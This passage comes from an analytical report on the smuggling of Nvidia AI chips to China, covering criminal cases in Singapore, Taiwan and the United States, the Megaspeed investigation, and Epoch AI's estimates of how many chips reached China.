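Singapore began investigating in February 2025, six months before US prosecutors announced the first of the five cases. K. Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, said an anonymous tip had prompted the inquiry and no foreign government had asked for it. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports the preliminary findings that servers from Dell and Super Micro, possibly containing Nvidia chips, went to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia. Shanmugam said he did not know for certain whether the servers had stayed in Malaysia.

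The main defendants ran a group of companies called Aperia. In February 2025, prosecutors charged its chief executive, Alan Wei Zhaolun, and head of sales, Aaron Woon Guo Jie, along with Li Ming, a Chinese national who controlled the company Luxuriate Your Life. They valued the transactions in the case at $390 million, according to Reuters' *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions* (2025). That is more than in any of the US cases except Super Micro. By April 2026, when Aperia's chief financial officer, Jenny Lim, became the fourth person charged, police had investigated 22 people and companies (Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026)).

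As in the US cases, the defendants allegedly lied to suppliers about who would end up with the servers. Between November 2023 and February 2025, Wei, Woon and Lim allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user. Li allegedly told Super Micro that his company would keep its servers and lease them out. In July 2026 prosecutors added charges and, for the first time in this investigation, charged companies.

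The police also barred the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million (US$43 million) and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges For Offences* (2026). Wei allegedly used S$38 million in criminal proceeds to help pay for the bungalow. If so, acting as the declared user was far more lucrative than Janford's entire business, which took in $3.89 million from China.

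Wei and the three Aperia companies are contesting every charge. *Nvidia chips case* (Alkhatib, 2026) reports that their lawyers asked the authorities to consider "regulatory flux" and said the deals had to comply with several countries' rules. Changing export rules might explain confusion about whether a resale was legal, but they are a weaker answer to the charge of naming a false user.

On November 13, 2026, a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, was charged on 41 counts, one for each purchase of servers from Aperia International by two companies where he held senior posts. The companies bought 917 servers in total. The police say he had reasonable grounds to believe the servers were the proceeds of fraud, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). If the charges are right, a second layer of local buyers was behind the declared user, which would have made the servers harder for a supplier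 to trace.

None of the fraud charges requires proof that a server reached China, so they are easier to bring, but convictions would not establish where the servers went. The cases were still pending in July 2026, more than 16 months after the first charges.

### Singapore's reply to its critics

In January 2025, US lawmakers singled out Singapore in a letter to the national security adviser. They wanted strict licensing for countries unwilling to crack down on shipments to China. The next month, Tan See Leng, then second minister for trade and industry, told Parliament that the Nvidia products physically delivered to Singapore accounted for less than 1 percent of the company's revenue. The other products Nvidia billed to Singaporean businesses went elsewhere.

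Tan's figure is good evidence that Nvidia's sales invoices don't show where chips go, but weaker evidence against the smuggling charge. Nvidia's revenue was then more than $100 billion a year, so even 1 percent would have been about $1 billion. And a server that Dell sold to Aperia might not count as an Nvidia sale to Singapore.

Singapore says it enforces its own laws, not other countries' export controls. Shanmugam repeated this in April 2026 when a member of Parliament asked about the Super Micro indictment, and added that the United States had not approached Singapore with information about any Singaporean involvement (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls*, 2026). The government says it expects companies to take foreign controls into account and does not condone using Singapore to get around them. Under this approach, someone who lies to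 a supplier can go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company that does so can be fined, but a reseller that has made no false statement may have broken no Singaporean law.

By November 2026 Singapore's government was also blaming the Americans. It said its police needed records from the countries where the servers came from and ended up, because they could not rely on what companies had declared in Singapore. It also said Super Micro had provided "limited cooperation". The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) says Singapore raised this with US officials in July 2025 and repeatedly asked the Justice Department and FBI for help from that September, but had received little.

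If this account is accurate, it weakens the claim that Singapore simply ignored the smuggling. The account may be incomplete, since US prosecutors were preparing a case involving Super Micro at some point in that period and could have had reasons not to share their evidence. On November 24, the day after the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong promised "very firm enforcement actions" against companies that broke Singapore's laws, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

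### Malaysia's permit rule

Malaysia first responded to the Singaporean case in March 2025, when its trade ministry said it was investigating the claim that the servers had come to Malaysia and would comment once it had more details (The Star's *Miti investigating allegation Nvidia's AI chips moved to Malaysia from Singapore* (2025)).

On July 14, 2025, the ministry announced that anyone exporting high-performance AI chips of US origin from Malaysia, or moving them through the country, would need a permit and would have to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. The ministry said the rule would close a gap while it considered adding the chips to Malaysia's list of strategic goods, and that the country would not tolerate attempts to evade export controls. This response was firmer than Singapore's because it brought the onward shipment itself under Malaysian law.

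The rule covers the part of the route that American sellers cannot see, but it depends on exporters declaring what they are shipping. Someone willing to lie to Dell about the end user may also lie to Malaysian customs, especially if the servers are in unmarked boxes. The rule does let local officers who open such a box act under their own law without first establishing that anyone deceived a supplier.

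The five US cases provide little evidence about whether the rule works, because the completed exports that prosecutors have dated all took place before it, including the Super Micro shipments of April and May 2025.

### Taiwan's indictments

Taiwan acted later than Singapore but has described the onward routes more precisely. In May 2026, prosecutors sought to detain three people suspected of using forged documents to export Nvidia servers. The Next Web's *Taiwan moves to detain three over alleged illegal high-end AI server exports* called this Taiwan's first formal crackdown on chip smuggling and attributed it to growing US pressure.

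On August 24 the Keelung District Prosecutors' Office announced that it had charged eight people over the exports, including senior managers from the Taiwan branches of international companies (Focus Taiwan, *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China*, 2026). One of the eight worked for Nvidia's Taiwan unit and two for Super Micro's. Some press reports gave the total as nine, which includes a defendant accused of siphoning money from a distributor in a related case (Taipei Times, 2026).

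Prosecutors say the group ordered 130 servers with B300s, a Blackwell chip newer than the B200, from Super Micro, using false documents that said the servers would go into a rented facility in Taiwan. Using a nearby location still required deception because the company's staff had to visit the customer before approving a purchase of more than eight such servers. Some defendants allegedly also created fake websites.

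Seventy-four of the servers reached China. Fifty went through Indonesia, 16 went straight to China, and eight went through Japan and then Hong Kong with the help of a Japanese company that some of the defendants had set up, according to the Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). Taiwanese customs stopped the other 56, which were supposed to go to a company in Japan, after noticing irregularities in their export. If each server held eight chips, about 590 chips reached China and about 450 were stopped.

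None of the five US cases has a known route through Indonesia or Japan. One group used three routes for 74 servers, which suggests that smugglers can change transit countries fairly easily once they have the chips. Getting approval from the seller may be harder, which would explain why insiders were valuable.

Prosecutors called the Nvidia manager, identified only by the surname Chang, the "key figure" who authorized the release of the chips. He is not the Super Micro manager with the same surname whom US prosecutors have charged. The charge matters to Nvidia's defense that it cannot control its chips after a sale, because an employee who approved a false order would have contributed to the problem before the sale. It remains an allegation, and prosecutors also said that both companies had "rigorous internal control procedures" that the defendants knew about and conspired to evade.

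Nvidia said it would work with the Taiwanese authorities to resolve the allegations. Super Micro said its cooperation had led to the arrests of its two employees, whom it now described as former. That contrasts with Singapore's complaint about the company, though Super Micro may have been more helpful in one investigation than in the other.

The main charges are breach of trust and document forgery. As in Singapore, the case centers on the alleged deception of the companies, but the Taiwanese prosecutors also say where the servers went. They want five-year prison terms for four of the defendants, according to the Associated Press, while TaiwanPlus' *Nvidia Manager Among Nine Indicted Over China Chip Sales* gives a maximum of six years. The two figures may cover different charges.

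The prosecutors respond to any suggestion of laxity by saying that the smugglers "severely" damaged Taiwan's international image and deserved punishment. They can also cite the 56 servers that customs stopped. But 16 servers allegedly went directly from Taiwan to China. Those are harder to excuse than the 50 that left for Indonesia, because customs officers had no third country's paperwork that could mislead them about the route.

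## How many separate networks there are

Moolenaar's description of chip smuggling as "pervasive" is partly a claim about how many separate groups are involved. Smuggling by many unconnected groups is also harder to stop than smuggling by one big ring, even if both move the same number of chips. The US cases have no known defendant in common and drew on several suppliers, which fits his description. However, most of the chips that investigators and journalists have traced belong to two alleged operations: the Super Micro scheme and one centered on Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that prosecutors have not charged with anything.

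### What the cases share

None of the 15 people charged in the five cases appears in more than one of them. This is weaker evidence that the networks are separate than it looks, because prosecutors who find a link between two groups will often charge them in the same case. In Operation Gatekeeper, for example, the Justice Department says that Gong and Yuan conspired separately with employees of the same Hong Kong logistics company and the same Chinese AI company. That case could also be counted as two schemes with a common customer.

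The table compares the five cases and a sixth, which prosecutors brought in October 2026 against Greg Lui, a California businessman.

| Case | Alleged start | Source of the chips | Customer in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | October 2022 | Not named | Not named |
| Thailand orders | May 2023 (planning) | A California hardware company; no sale completed | Not named |
| Greg Lui | 2023 | US manufacturers, not named | The Chinese government, according to the FBI |
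| Janford Realtor | September 2023 | Several suppliers, including Raymond's company | Not named |
| Super Micro | Around October 2023 | Super Micro | Several, including Alibaba, according to Bloomberg; Alibaba denies it |
| Operation Gatekeeper | November 2023 or earlier | Lenovo, a Massachusetts vendor and others | An AI company, not named |

Super Micro is the supplier that comes up most often. The Gatekeeper group allegedly wanted its servers too, and prosecutors in Singapore and Taiwan say that defendants there lied to the company to get them. But Super Micro is one of the main makers of these machines, so unconnected buyers will often choose it. A corrupt employee who served two rings would be much stronger evidence of a connection, but no prosecutor has publicly described one. Smugglers also turned to other suppliers. Hsu bought from Lenovo, and the Janford defendants tried to export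 Hewlett Packard Enterprise machines.

Hidden links between the rings are most likely among the buyers, because officials have said little about them. If a few large Chinese companies placed most of the orders, rings that were separate in the United States could still depend on the same customers.

All six schemes allegedly began between October 2022, when the first controls came in, and November 2023, soon after BIS tightened them. This timing suggests that several groups spotted the same opportunity at about the same time, which supports the idea that the smuggling was broad. But none of the six US cases shows a ring forming after the arrests began in August 2025. Taiwan's prosecutions come closer to showing this, because they involve B300 servers, which were too new to have been smuggled in 2023 or 2024.

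### The case against Greg Lui

Agents arrested Lui, 38, on October 1, 2026, two days after a grand jury in Los Angeles indicted him. He owns EarthMade Computer, a technology company in City of Industry, California. The Justice Department accuses him of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). His would be the second-largest of the six cases by value. He faces charges of conspiring to violate the export control law, smuggling, and conspiring to launder money. Early reports of the arrest did not mention a plea, and the allegations remain unproven.

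Prosecutors say Lui and others bought the servers through EarthMade in 2023 and 2024 and sent them to China through countries including Malaysia and Singapore. As in the other cases, the sellers allegedly received false documents naming an acceptable end user. Kovar (2026) reports in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* that EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. The rest of the $300 million must have come from other payers or in other months, unless some buyers never paid.

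The indictment describes one order in detail. In January 2024 Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and had them shipped from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The packing list showed that they held controlled GPUs, according to IANS's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (2026), so nobody had to disguise the shipment at the US border. In March an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian government official to say that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China. The writer may have thought this harmless, since Malaysia had no permit rule for such shipments until July 2025. If the email is genuine, at least one person in the Malaysian government had written evidence of the route sixteen months before that rule.

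At about $280,000 per server, $300 million would have bought roughly 1,070 servers. At eight chips per server, that is about 8,500 chips, more than Hsu agreed to buy.

FBI official Roman Rozhavsky said Lui had allegedly sold the technology to "the Chinese government", but the account of the 27 servers mentions only a buyer based in China. Prosecutors can win on all three charges without proving that the state was the customer, so a conviction might not settle whether it was.

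Press coverage has also made the case look more like Super Micro's than it is. IANS quotes a Justice Department official saying that the indictment describes "staged dummy servers to mislead inspectors". The department used almost the same sentence about the Super Micro defendants in March, and its announcement of Lui's arrest quotes the same official saying something else. IANS appears to have attached the March quotation to Lui's case. Kovar found that EarthMade's website offered many servers based on Super Micro products, but the department has not said who made the servers Lui allegedly exported.

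ALX Solutions is more likely to be connected to EarthMade, though this is still speculative. Its El Monte office was a few miles from EarthMade, also in the San Gabriel Valley, and it too allegedly shipped to freight businesses in Malaysia and Singapore in 2024. The same federal prosecutors' office brought both cases but has not alleged a link. The money also moved differently, since EarthMade's came from Malaysian shippers, while the companies that received ALX's goods paid it nothing. If those shippers turned out to be among ALX's recipients, there would be one fewer independent network.

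### Other charges since the April hearing

Lui's is probably the only new US case of this kind between the April hearing and mid-November. The Justice Department's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), dated November 17, counts 17 defendants in six chip smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. Lui's case and the five earlier ones match both totals if Hao Global, the company that pleaded guilty alongside Hsu, is counted with the 16 people. The department published no list, however, and if it counted only people, this report is missing one defendant. Its count would also leave out any indictment that was still sealed.

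One new case in seven months is a much slower pace than five in under eight months. Little can be inferred from the difference, because prosecutors did not indict Lui until September 2026 for alleged conduct that ended in 2024. Rings active in 2025 may not reach court until 2027 or later.

EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) puts the total in Singapore's server-fraud investigation at five people and six companies. The newest defendants include Superphi and NJ Global Financial, where Shi held senior posts. It is unclear how many networks the investigation covers. Singapore charged Aperia's executives and Li Ming on the same occasion, while Epoch AI lists Aperia and Li as separate operators. They could reasonably be counted as one network or two, so any exact total depends partly on how the defendants are grouped.

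### Megaspeed's missing chips

The Megaspeed case could be as large as the Super Micro case. Megaspeed rents out computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia. According to Tom's Hardware, a Chinese gaming business spun it off and rebranded it in Singapore. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 GPUs, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI. Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites.

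The difference is about 50,000 chips, worth roughly $1.7 billion at the average import price. This does not prove that 50,000 chips went to China, because some may have been in transit, in storage or at a site that Nvidia had not visited. The import figure reportedly comes from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, which a company called Big Trade Data compiled, according to Crypto News Navigator. A server that entered both countries could be counted twice. Nvidia's count may also have been months older than the last imports. Epoch AI considers the whole range possible, including that none of the chips reached China.

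Megaspeed's early history gives more reason for suspicion. McGuire, citing the New York Times, reports that it became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership moved from a holding company belonging to Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, to a new Singaporean one. The Commerce Department had tightened its rules on sales to companies headquartered in China three weeks before that transfer. Megaspeed had no customers at the time and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then received billions of dollars in financing and a commitment from Alibaba to be its main customer.

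These facts would also fit a company set up to rent chips to Alibaba from abroad, which US rules largely permitted until November 2026. Megaspeed could be a Chinese company in disguise without being a smuggling operation. Only the chips that entered China matter for a count of smuggling networks.

If Megaspeed did divert chips, it probably did so independently of the Super Micro scheme. Epoch AI thinks Megaspeed and Company-1 are different firms and says Megaspeed's reported suppliers were Nvidia and Aivres. Aivres is the US affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Commerce Department's blacklist. But the two cases may share a source of demand, because reporters have named Alibaba as a lawful customer in one and an unlawful customer in the other.

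### The investigations of Megaspeed

According to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments, Commerce began investigating in 2024 after it noticed suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. In the statement, the departments promise to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred" but do not accuse Megaspeed of a crime. The United States blacklisted the company on November 23, but by early December prosecutors had announced no charges.

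The departments published the statement partly to rebut press coverage. A week earlier, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) had summarized a New York Times report that the Commerce Department's investigation stalled after a lawyer for Nvidia intervened. The statement does not mention a lawyer. Both accounts could be partly true if Commerce stopped its own work and the Justice Department then carried on, but they suggest very different reasons for the change. The departments were also defending their own conduct, so their account is not neutral.

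McGuire reports that Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers, potentially including Aivres, even after Nvidia's "no sell" decision. American companies could lawfully sell to Aivres because of the gap in the controls that Burnham had pointed out.

Singapore's narrower inquiry examined suspected false declarations over server purchases. Police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offense, according to *US investigates Nvidia partner Megaspeed over China spy suspicions*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They gave her a warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information that downplayed her role in the company, and Singapore has barred her from returning. Investigations of Megaspeed and six other people continue. The finding on Alice Huang concerns what she told suppliers or officials and does not establish where the chips went.

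Megaspeed says it conducts a "legitimate and lawful business" and that Alice Huang left on August 30, 2025. Some US officials suspect she had ties to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Reuters could not verify the press allegations of spying. Her possible ties to Beijing have no direct bearing on whether 50,000 chips are missing.

Moolenaar went beyond the evidence on December 2, when he complained in a statement from the House Select Committee on China that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, could not answer questions about "the Alice Huang smuggling ring". Nobody had charged Huang or Megaspeed with smuggling. His April remarks were at least based on prosecutions. If he now counts Megaspeed as a ring, he is including a company that is only under investigation.

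### What Jensen Huang told Congress

Sources from November disagree about Jensen Huang's job because it changed twice. Nvidia announced his resignation as president, chief executive and director on November 12, after press reports about his relationship with Alice Huang. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the board reinstated him on November 23, days after its chair had said it did not intend to. Reuters was therefore right to call him the former chief executive on November 17, and he was chief executive again when he testified.

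House members questioned Jensen Huang in private for nearly twelve hours on December 1. He mostly replied "I do not recall" or "I don't know", according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026). Two days later, he told senators that smuggling was happening further down the supply chain, and said Nvidia was still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed, including affiliates it had learned about from recent press reports, according to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

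That last answer is the most useful for counting networks. Eighteen months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, it was still learning from journalists which other companies belonged to the group. Nvidia has better sales records than any outsider, so if it could not list one customer's affiliates, probably nobody has a full list of the networks that handle its chips. Huang may also have said little for legal reasons, because a criminal investigation was open.

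Huang did not tell senators how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. McGuire writes that Huang claimed not to have known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips. That wording makes the diversion sound like a fact, but no court or prosecutor has yet established it. On the day of the hearing, a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

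### Many schemes, two large ones

Epoch AI's database, published in April 2026, lists 12 people or organizations that prosecutors or journalists have linked to diverted or missing chips. That number makes the trade look broad. Those listed range from a college student with six chips and a Shenzhen merchant with 60 to brokers who handled thousands.

The smuggling looks much more concentrated when measured by number of chips. Super Micro accounts for about 80,000 of the roughly 157,000 chips on the list and Megaspeed for 50,000, which leaves about one-sixth for the other ten entries. If Megaspeed's missing chips are found in a warehouse, the Super Micro scheme would account for about three-quarters of the remainder. Adding Lui's roughly 8,500 chips would not change these shares much.

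The imbalance may come partly from how people find these cases. A company that buys billions of dollars' worth of servers attracts attention from auditors, customs analysts and reporters, while a student with six chips can easily go unnoticed. Schemes missing from the list are therefore probably smaller than the two at the top, though there could be many of them.

### Sellers inside China

Reporters have found far more chip sellers in China than prosecutors have found smugglers. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors advertising restricted Nvidia chips online and spoke to 25 of them. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11. Epoch AI, which summarizes both investigations, points out that selling the chips is not illegal inside China. Sellers can therefore advertise openly, which makes them much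 easier to count than smugglers.

Most of the reported deals were modest. Many of the sellers in the Journal's reporting had dozens of chips a month, and one vendor told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. A few deals were much larger. Another vendor described a single order for 2,000 chips, and a broker calling himself William arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 for a Chinese appliance company. William's order was so big that Nvidia required an on-site inspection to check that the equipment was properly installed.

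The July 2025 Financial Times report that Huizenga cited describes a trade of more than $1 billion worth of chips over about three months, when the US government was blocking sales of the H20. The B200 was then the most sought-after and most widely available model. One seller, Gate of the Era, allegedly accounted for almost $400 million, so even among sellers a single business had a large share of the market.

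A few smugglers could supply many sellers. An importer with 2,000 chips could supply a hundred shops with 20 each, and every shop would look like a separate source to a reporter. Brokers can also advertise chips they do not have and look for stock only after a customer orders, so several of them may be offering the same servers. The Journal and the Times searched the same market a month apart. Many of the sellers they found may be the same businesses, so adding the two counts would be wrong.

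The overlap with the Super Micro case could be very large, with that one scheme supplying most or nearly all of the $1 billion market. Prosecutors allege that $510 million worth of servers were diverted during the period the Financial Times studied. The newspaper's article repeatedly mentions Super Micro machines, and Liaw had been promising B200s. Epoch AI estimates that chips can sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. At that markup, the diverted servers would have sold for between about $770 million and $1 billion.

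That is an upper limit. Some of the servers may have gone straight to large customers rather than through a dealer, and the Financial Times also found Dell and Asus products on sale, which must have come from elsewhere. Epoch AI says it cannot tell how much of the Super Micro equipment in the article came through Company-1 and how much through smaller smugglers.

The 2024 reports are better evidence of many small sources, because the Super Micro scheme had not yet reached its later pace and many sellers handled only dozens of chips. But Lui, the Gatekeeper group and Singapore's Aperia were also allegedly active that year, and any of them could have supplied dozens of shops.

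## From the cases to a total

The five US cases add up to as many as 144,500 H100-equivalents sent to China, and the Super Micro case accounts for about 98 percent of them. The much higher figures in public debate are estimates that include undetected smuggling. The most detailed estimate, from Epoch AI, is 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, though the true number could plausibly be less than half or more than twice that.

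An H100-equivalent is a unit for adding up different chips, based on each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic relative to an H100's. An A100 counts as about a third of an H100, an H200 as one, and a B200 as about two and a half.

### Adding up the five cases

Prosecutors' biggest numbers usually describe what the defendants ordered or bought, which can be far more than what left the country.

| Case | Ordered or bought | Exported | Seized or stopped | Never shipped |
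|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion in servers, about 80,000 chips | At least $510 million worth, about 16,000 chips; allegedly "most" of the servers ordered at the defendants' direction | None reported | Not known |
| Operation Gatekeeper | More than 7,000 chips | 1,776 chips | More than $50 million in goods and cash | Possibly half the chips or more |
| ALX Solutions | About 1,600 chips | About 1,600 chips | None reported | None alleged |
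| Janford Realtor | About 530 chips | 400 A100s | About 130 H100s and H200s | Possibly some of the stopped chips |
| Thailand orders | About 4,800 controlled chips, with more sought | None | None | All |

Several of these counts are converted from dollar amounts. Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion in Super Micro servers to about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, for a total of 141,000 H100-equivalents. At the same price per chip, the $510 million in shipments would be about 16,000 chips. Epoch AI's figure of 1,600 chips for ALX would be worth about $37 million at the price Hsu paid in Gatekeeper, which is consistent with the Justice Department's "tens of millions".

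The Gatekeeper figure of 1,776 chips is firmer, because Epoch AI took it from Hsu's plea deal. Those chips would have cost around $40 million, which gives some support to the local press estimate that about $50 million worth reached China. That estimate had looked high next to the single $10.8 million order known to have arrived in Hong Kong.

Epoch AI's figures for Super Micro (141,000), Hsu's company Hao Global (1,776), ALX (1,600) and Janford (126) add up to about 144,500 H100-equivalents. The Thailand orders add nothing because no servers shipped. For Gatekeeper, the total includes only chips believed to have reached China, while for Super Micro it includes everything Company-1 bought. If only the $510 million in specific shipments is counted for Super Micro, the total drops to about 32,000, and Super Micro still makes up almost nine-tenths of it.

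There is some evidence for a number well above 32,000. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, notes that $2.5 billion worth of servers would need more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. If Company-1 is the Bangkok firm OBON, as Bloomberg reported, it is hard to see where the company could have run them all. That fits the prosecutors' claim that most of the servers went elsewhere, but doesn't show how many reached China.

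Admissions account for very little of the total. Hsu's chips make up just over 1 percent of it, and the guilty plea that probably belongs to the ALX case would add about the same amount. Sun's plea in the Super Micro case came without a public figure for the number of servers.

The charges against Greg Lui came too late to be included in Epoch AI's list. If his roughly 8,500 chips were H100s or similar, his case would be more than twice as large as Gatekeeper, ALX and Janford combined, but would raise the total by only about 6 percent.

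### Epoch AI's list of allegations

Epoch AI estimates total smuggling in two ways. The first, which it calls diversion, starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say left the legitimate supply chain. The second, resale, starts with the dealers who sell smuggled chips in China. In principle, both methods should count every smuggled chip, so their totals should be similar.

The diversion list comes to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Super Micro accounts for 141,000 and Megaspeed for 111,000, together about 89 percent. Neither allegation has gone to trial, and Megaspeed faces no criminal charge. The other ten entries add up to less than 30,000, and some of them are also converted from other figures. For example, Epoch AI appears to have divided the $390 million in Singapore's fraud case by $25,000 per chip to get 15,600 chips for Aperia and Li Ming.

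The model then discounts the list. It uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion in diverted servers for Super Micro, and zero to 50,000 chips for Megaspeed. It also assumes that the allegations are about 80 percent accurate overall, with a range of 61 to 94 percent. After that, it scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling.

Since none of these inputs is known exactly, Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value from each input's range, calculates a total, and repeats this many times. On the diversion side, the median result is about 530,000 H100-equivalents, and the middle 90 percent of results, called the 90 percent interval, run from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

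A rough calculation shows where that number comes from. The midpoints for Super Micro and Megaspeed, plus the smaller entries, add up to about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Multiplying by 80 percent for accuracy leaves about 150,000. If investigators have found a quarter of all smuggling, the total is about 600,000. The simulation gives a somewhat lower figure because it samples from the full ranges and applies further discounts to individual cases.

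The Megaspeed entry has become more doubtful since Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026. According to Grunewald, Nvidia later said that it had visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. It did not say how many it found. But Nvidia had told US officials that it visited eight data center operators, and two of them denied having Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia also has an interest in the chips being accounted for. If all of them were, the rough total above would fall from about 600,000 to about 430,000.

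Another allegation, also too late for the list, instead suggests a higher total. Grunewald cites a report in The Information that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, helped arrange at least $7.5 billion in shipments through Chinese companies, which moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is more than the 157,000 chips on Epoch AI's entire list. But the allegation comes from two unnamed people who know her, nobody has charged her with smuggling, and it is unclear how many of the chips were also among Megaspeed's purchases. Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips. Adding the 240,000 to the list would be a mistake, but a future version of the model would have to account for the allegation.

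### The detection rate

The largest source of uncertainty on the diversion side is the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that authorities or journalists have found. Suppose they had confirmed that 100,000 smuggled chips reached China:

| Detection rate | Implied total |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1 million chips |
| 25 percent | 400,000 chips |
| 80 percent | 125,000 chips |

So the same evidence supports totals that differ by a factor of eight. This example illustrates only one step of Epoch AI's full model, which also discounts doubtful allegations, draws the detection rate at random and includes the resale evidence.

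Epoch AI uses a median rate of about 25 percent. The main text gives a range of 10 to 80 percent, but a footnote gives 10 to 60 percent. In the example, using 60 percent instead of 80 as the highest rate would raise the low end of the estimate from 125,000 chips to about 167,000, with little effect on the median.

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI drew on research that found detection rates of 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. It argues that these crimes are better comparisons than drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can often reconstruct earlier deals from the records. The ALX case fits that argument, since the Justice Department found at least 20 earlier shipments in export records. But chip brokers with front companies abroad may be harder to catch than American taxpayers.

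Applying one detection rate to the whole list is also questionable, because the cases differ so much in size. If investigators have found a quarter of all smuggled chips, the other three-quarters would have to come from several more schemes as large as the one alleged at Super Micro, or from a great many small ones. Very large schemes are probably easier to detect than small ones. If most of them are already known, multiplying the Super Micro figure by four makes the total too high.

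But large schemes can stay hidden for a long time. Prosecutors say Lui exported more than $300 million worth of servers in 2023 and 2024, but the public learned of it only in October 2026. His case is the kind of undetected smuggling that Epoch AI's model allowed for, though its 8,500 chips are a small part of the several hundred thousand H100-equivalents that, by the model's estimate, were still undetected.

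### Counting dealers instead of smugglers

Epoch AI estimates resales by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, it assumes between 38 and 150 dealers. The range for 2025 is wider, 20 to 200, because fewer journalists counted them that year. A typical dealer sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. For April to July 2025, when the US government was blocking H20 sales, Epoch AI allows for rates of up to about 40,000 a year to account for sellers as large as Gate of the Era.

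Within these ranges, annual sales could be anywhere from fewer than 8,000 chips, if 38 dealers sold 204 each, to 1.8 million, if 150 dealers sold 12,000 each. The simulation rarely combines two extremes like these, but it does produce some very high totals.

Some Chinese companies may arrange their own imports without a dealer. Epoch AI assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through dealers and raises the total to cover the rest. The resale estimate has a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

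Multiplying the number of dealers by sales per dealer counts a server twice if one dealer sells it to another. The count may also miss large dealers who never advertise or talk to reporters, so the total could be too high or too low.

### How the two sides become one estimate

Epoch AI then averages random results from the two sides, giving more weight to diversion because indictments list specific quantities for some of those cases. The combined median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

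The average is weighted toward 530,000 but ends up closer to 700,000 because both sides produce a few extremely high totals, which raise an average more than the low totals reduce it. For example, if one side gives 400,000 and the other gives 2 million, an equally weighted average is 1.2 million. The combined median therefore depends partly on how Epoch AI merged the two sides.

Averaging also narrows the interval, because the two sides rarely come out very low or very high together, but the added precision is real only if their errors are independent. Five of the twelve entries on the diversion list also appear in the resale evidence, although all five are small. A bigger problem is that the Super Micro scheme may have supplied much of the market that the Financial Times described in July 2025. If reporters and prosecutors were describing the same servers, the agreement between the two sides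 is good evidence that those servers reached China, but weaker evidence about smuggling that neither has seen.

In one passage, Epoch AI writes that the true total is "almost certain" to be higher than 300,000, which sounds more certain than its own results allow. Its interval leaves about a 5 percent chance that the total is below 290,000. The diversion-side estimate alone leaves the same chance that it is below 180,000.

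### Two other estimates with many of the same inputs

The first detailed public estimate came from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Their paper *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

Their model has two smuggling routes. In one, smugglers use shell companies to buy fairly small batches of chips from resellers in third countries. In the other, they set up a working cloud company abroad, buy large numbers of chips directly from server makers and send some of them on to China. The second route closely resembles what officials suspected Megaspeed of doing, although the estimate came out before most of the reporting on the company. The model weights each route by how likely the researchers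 considered it to be.

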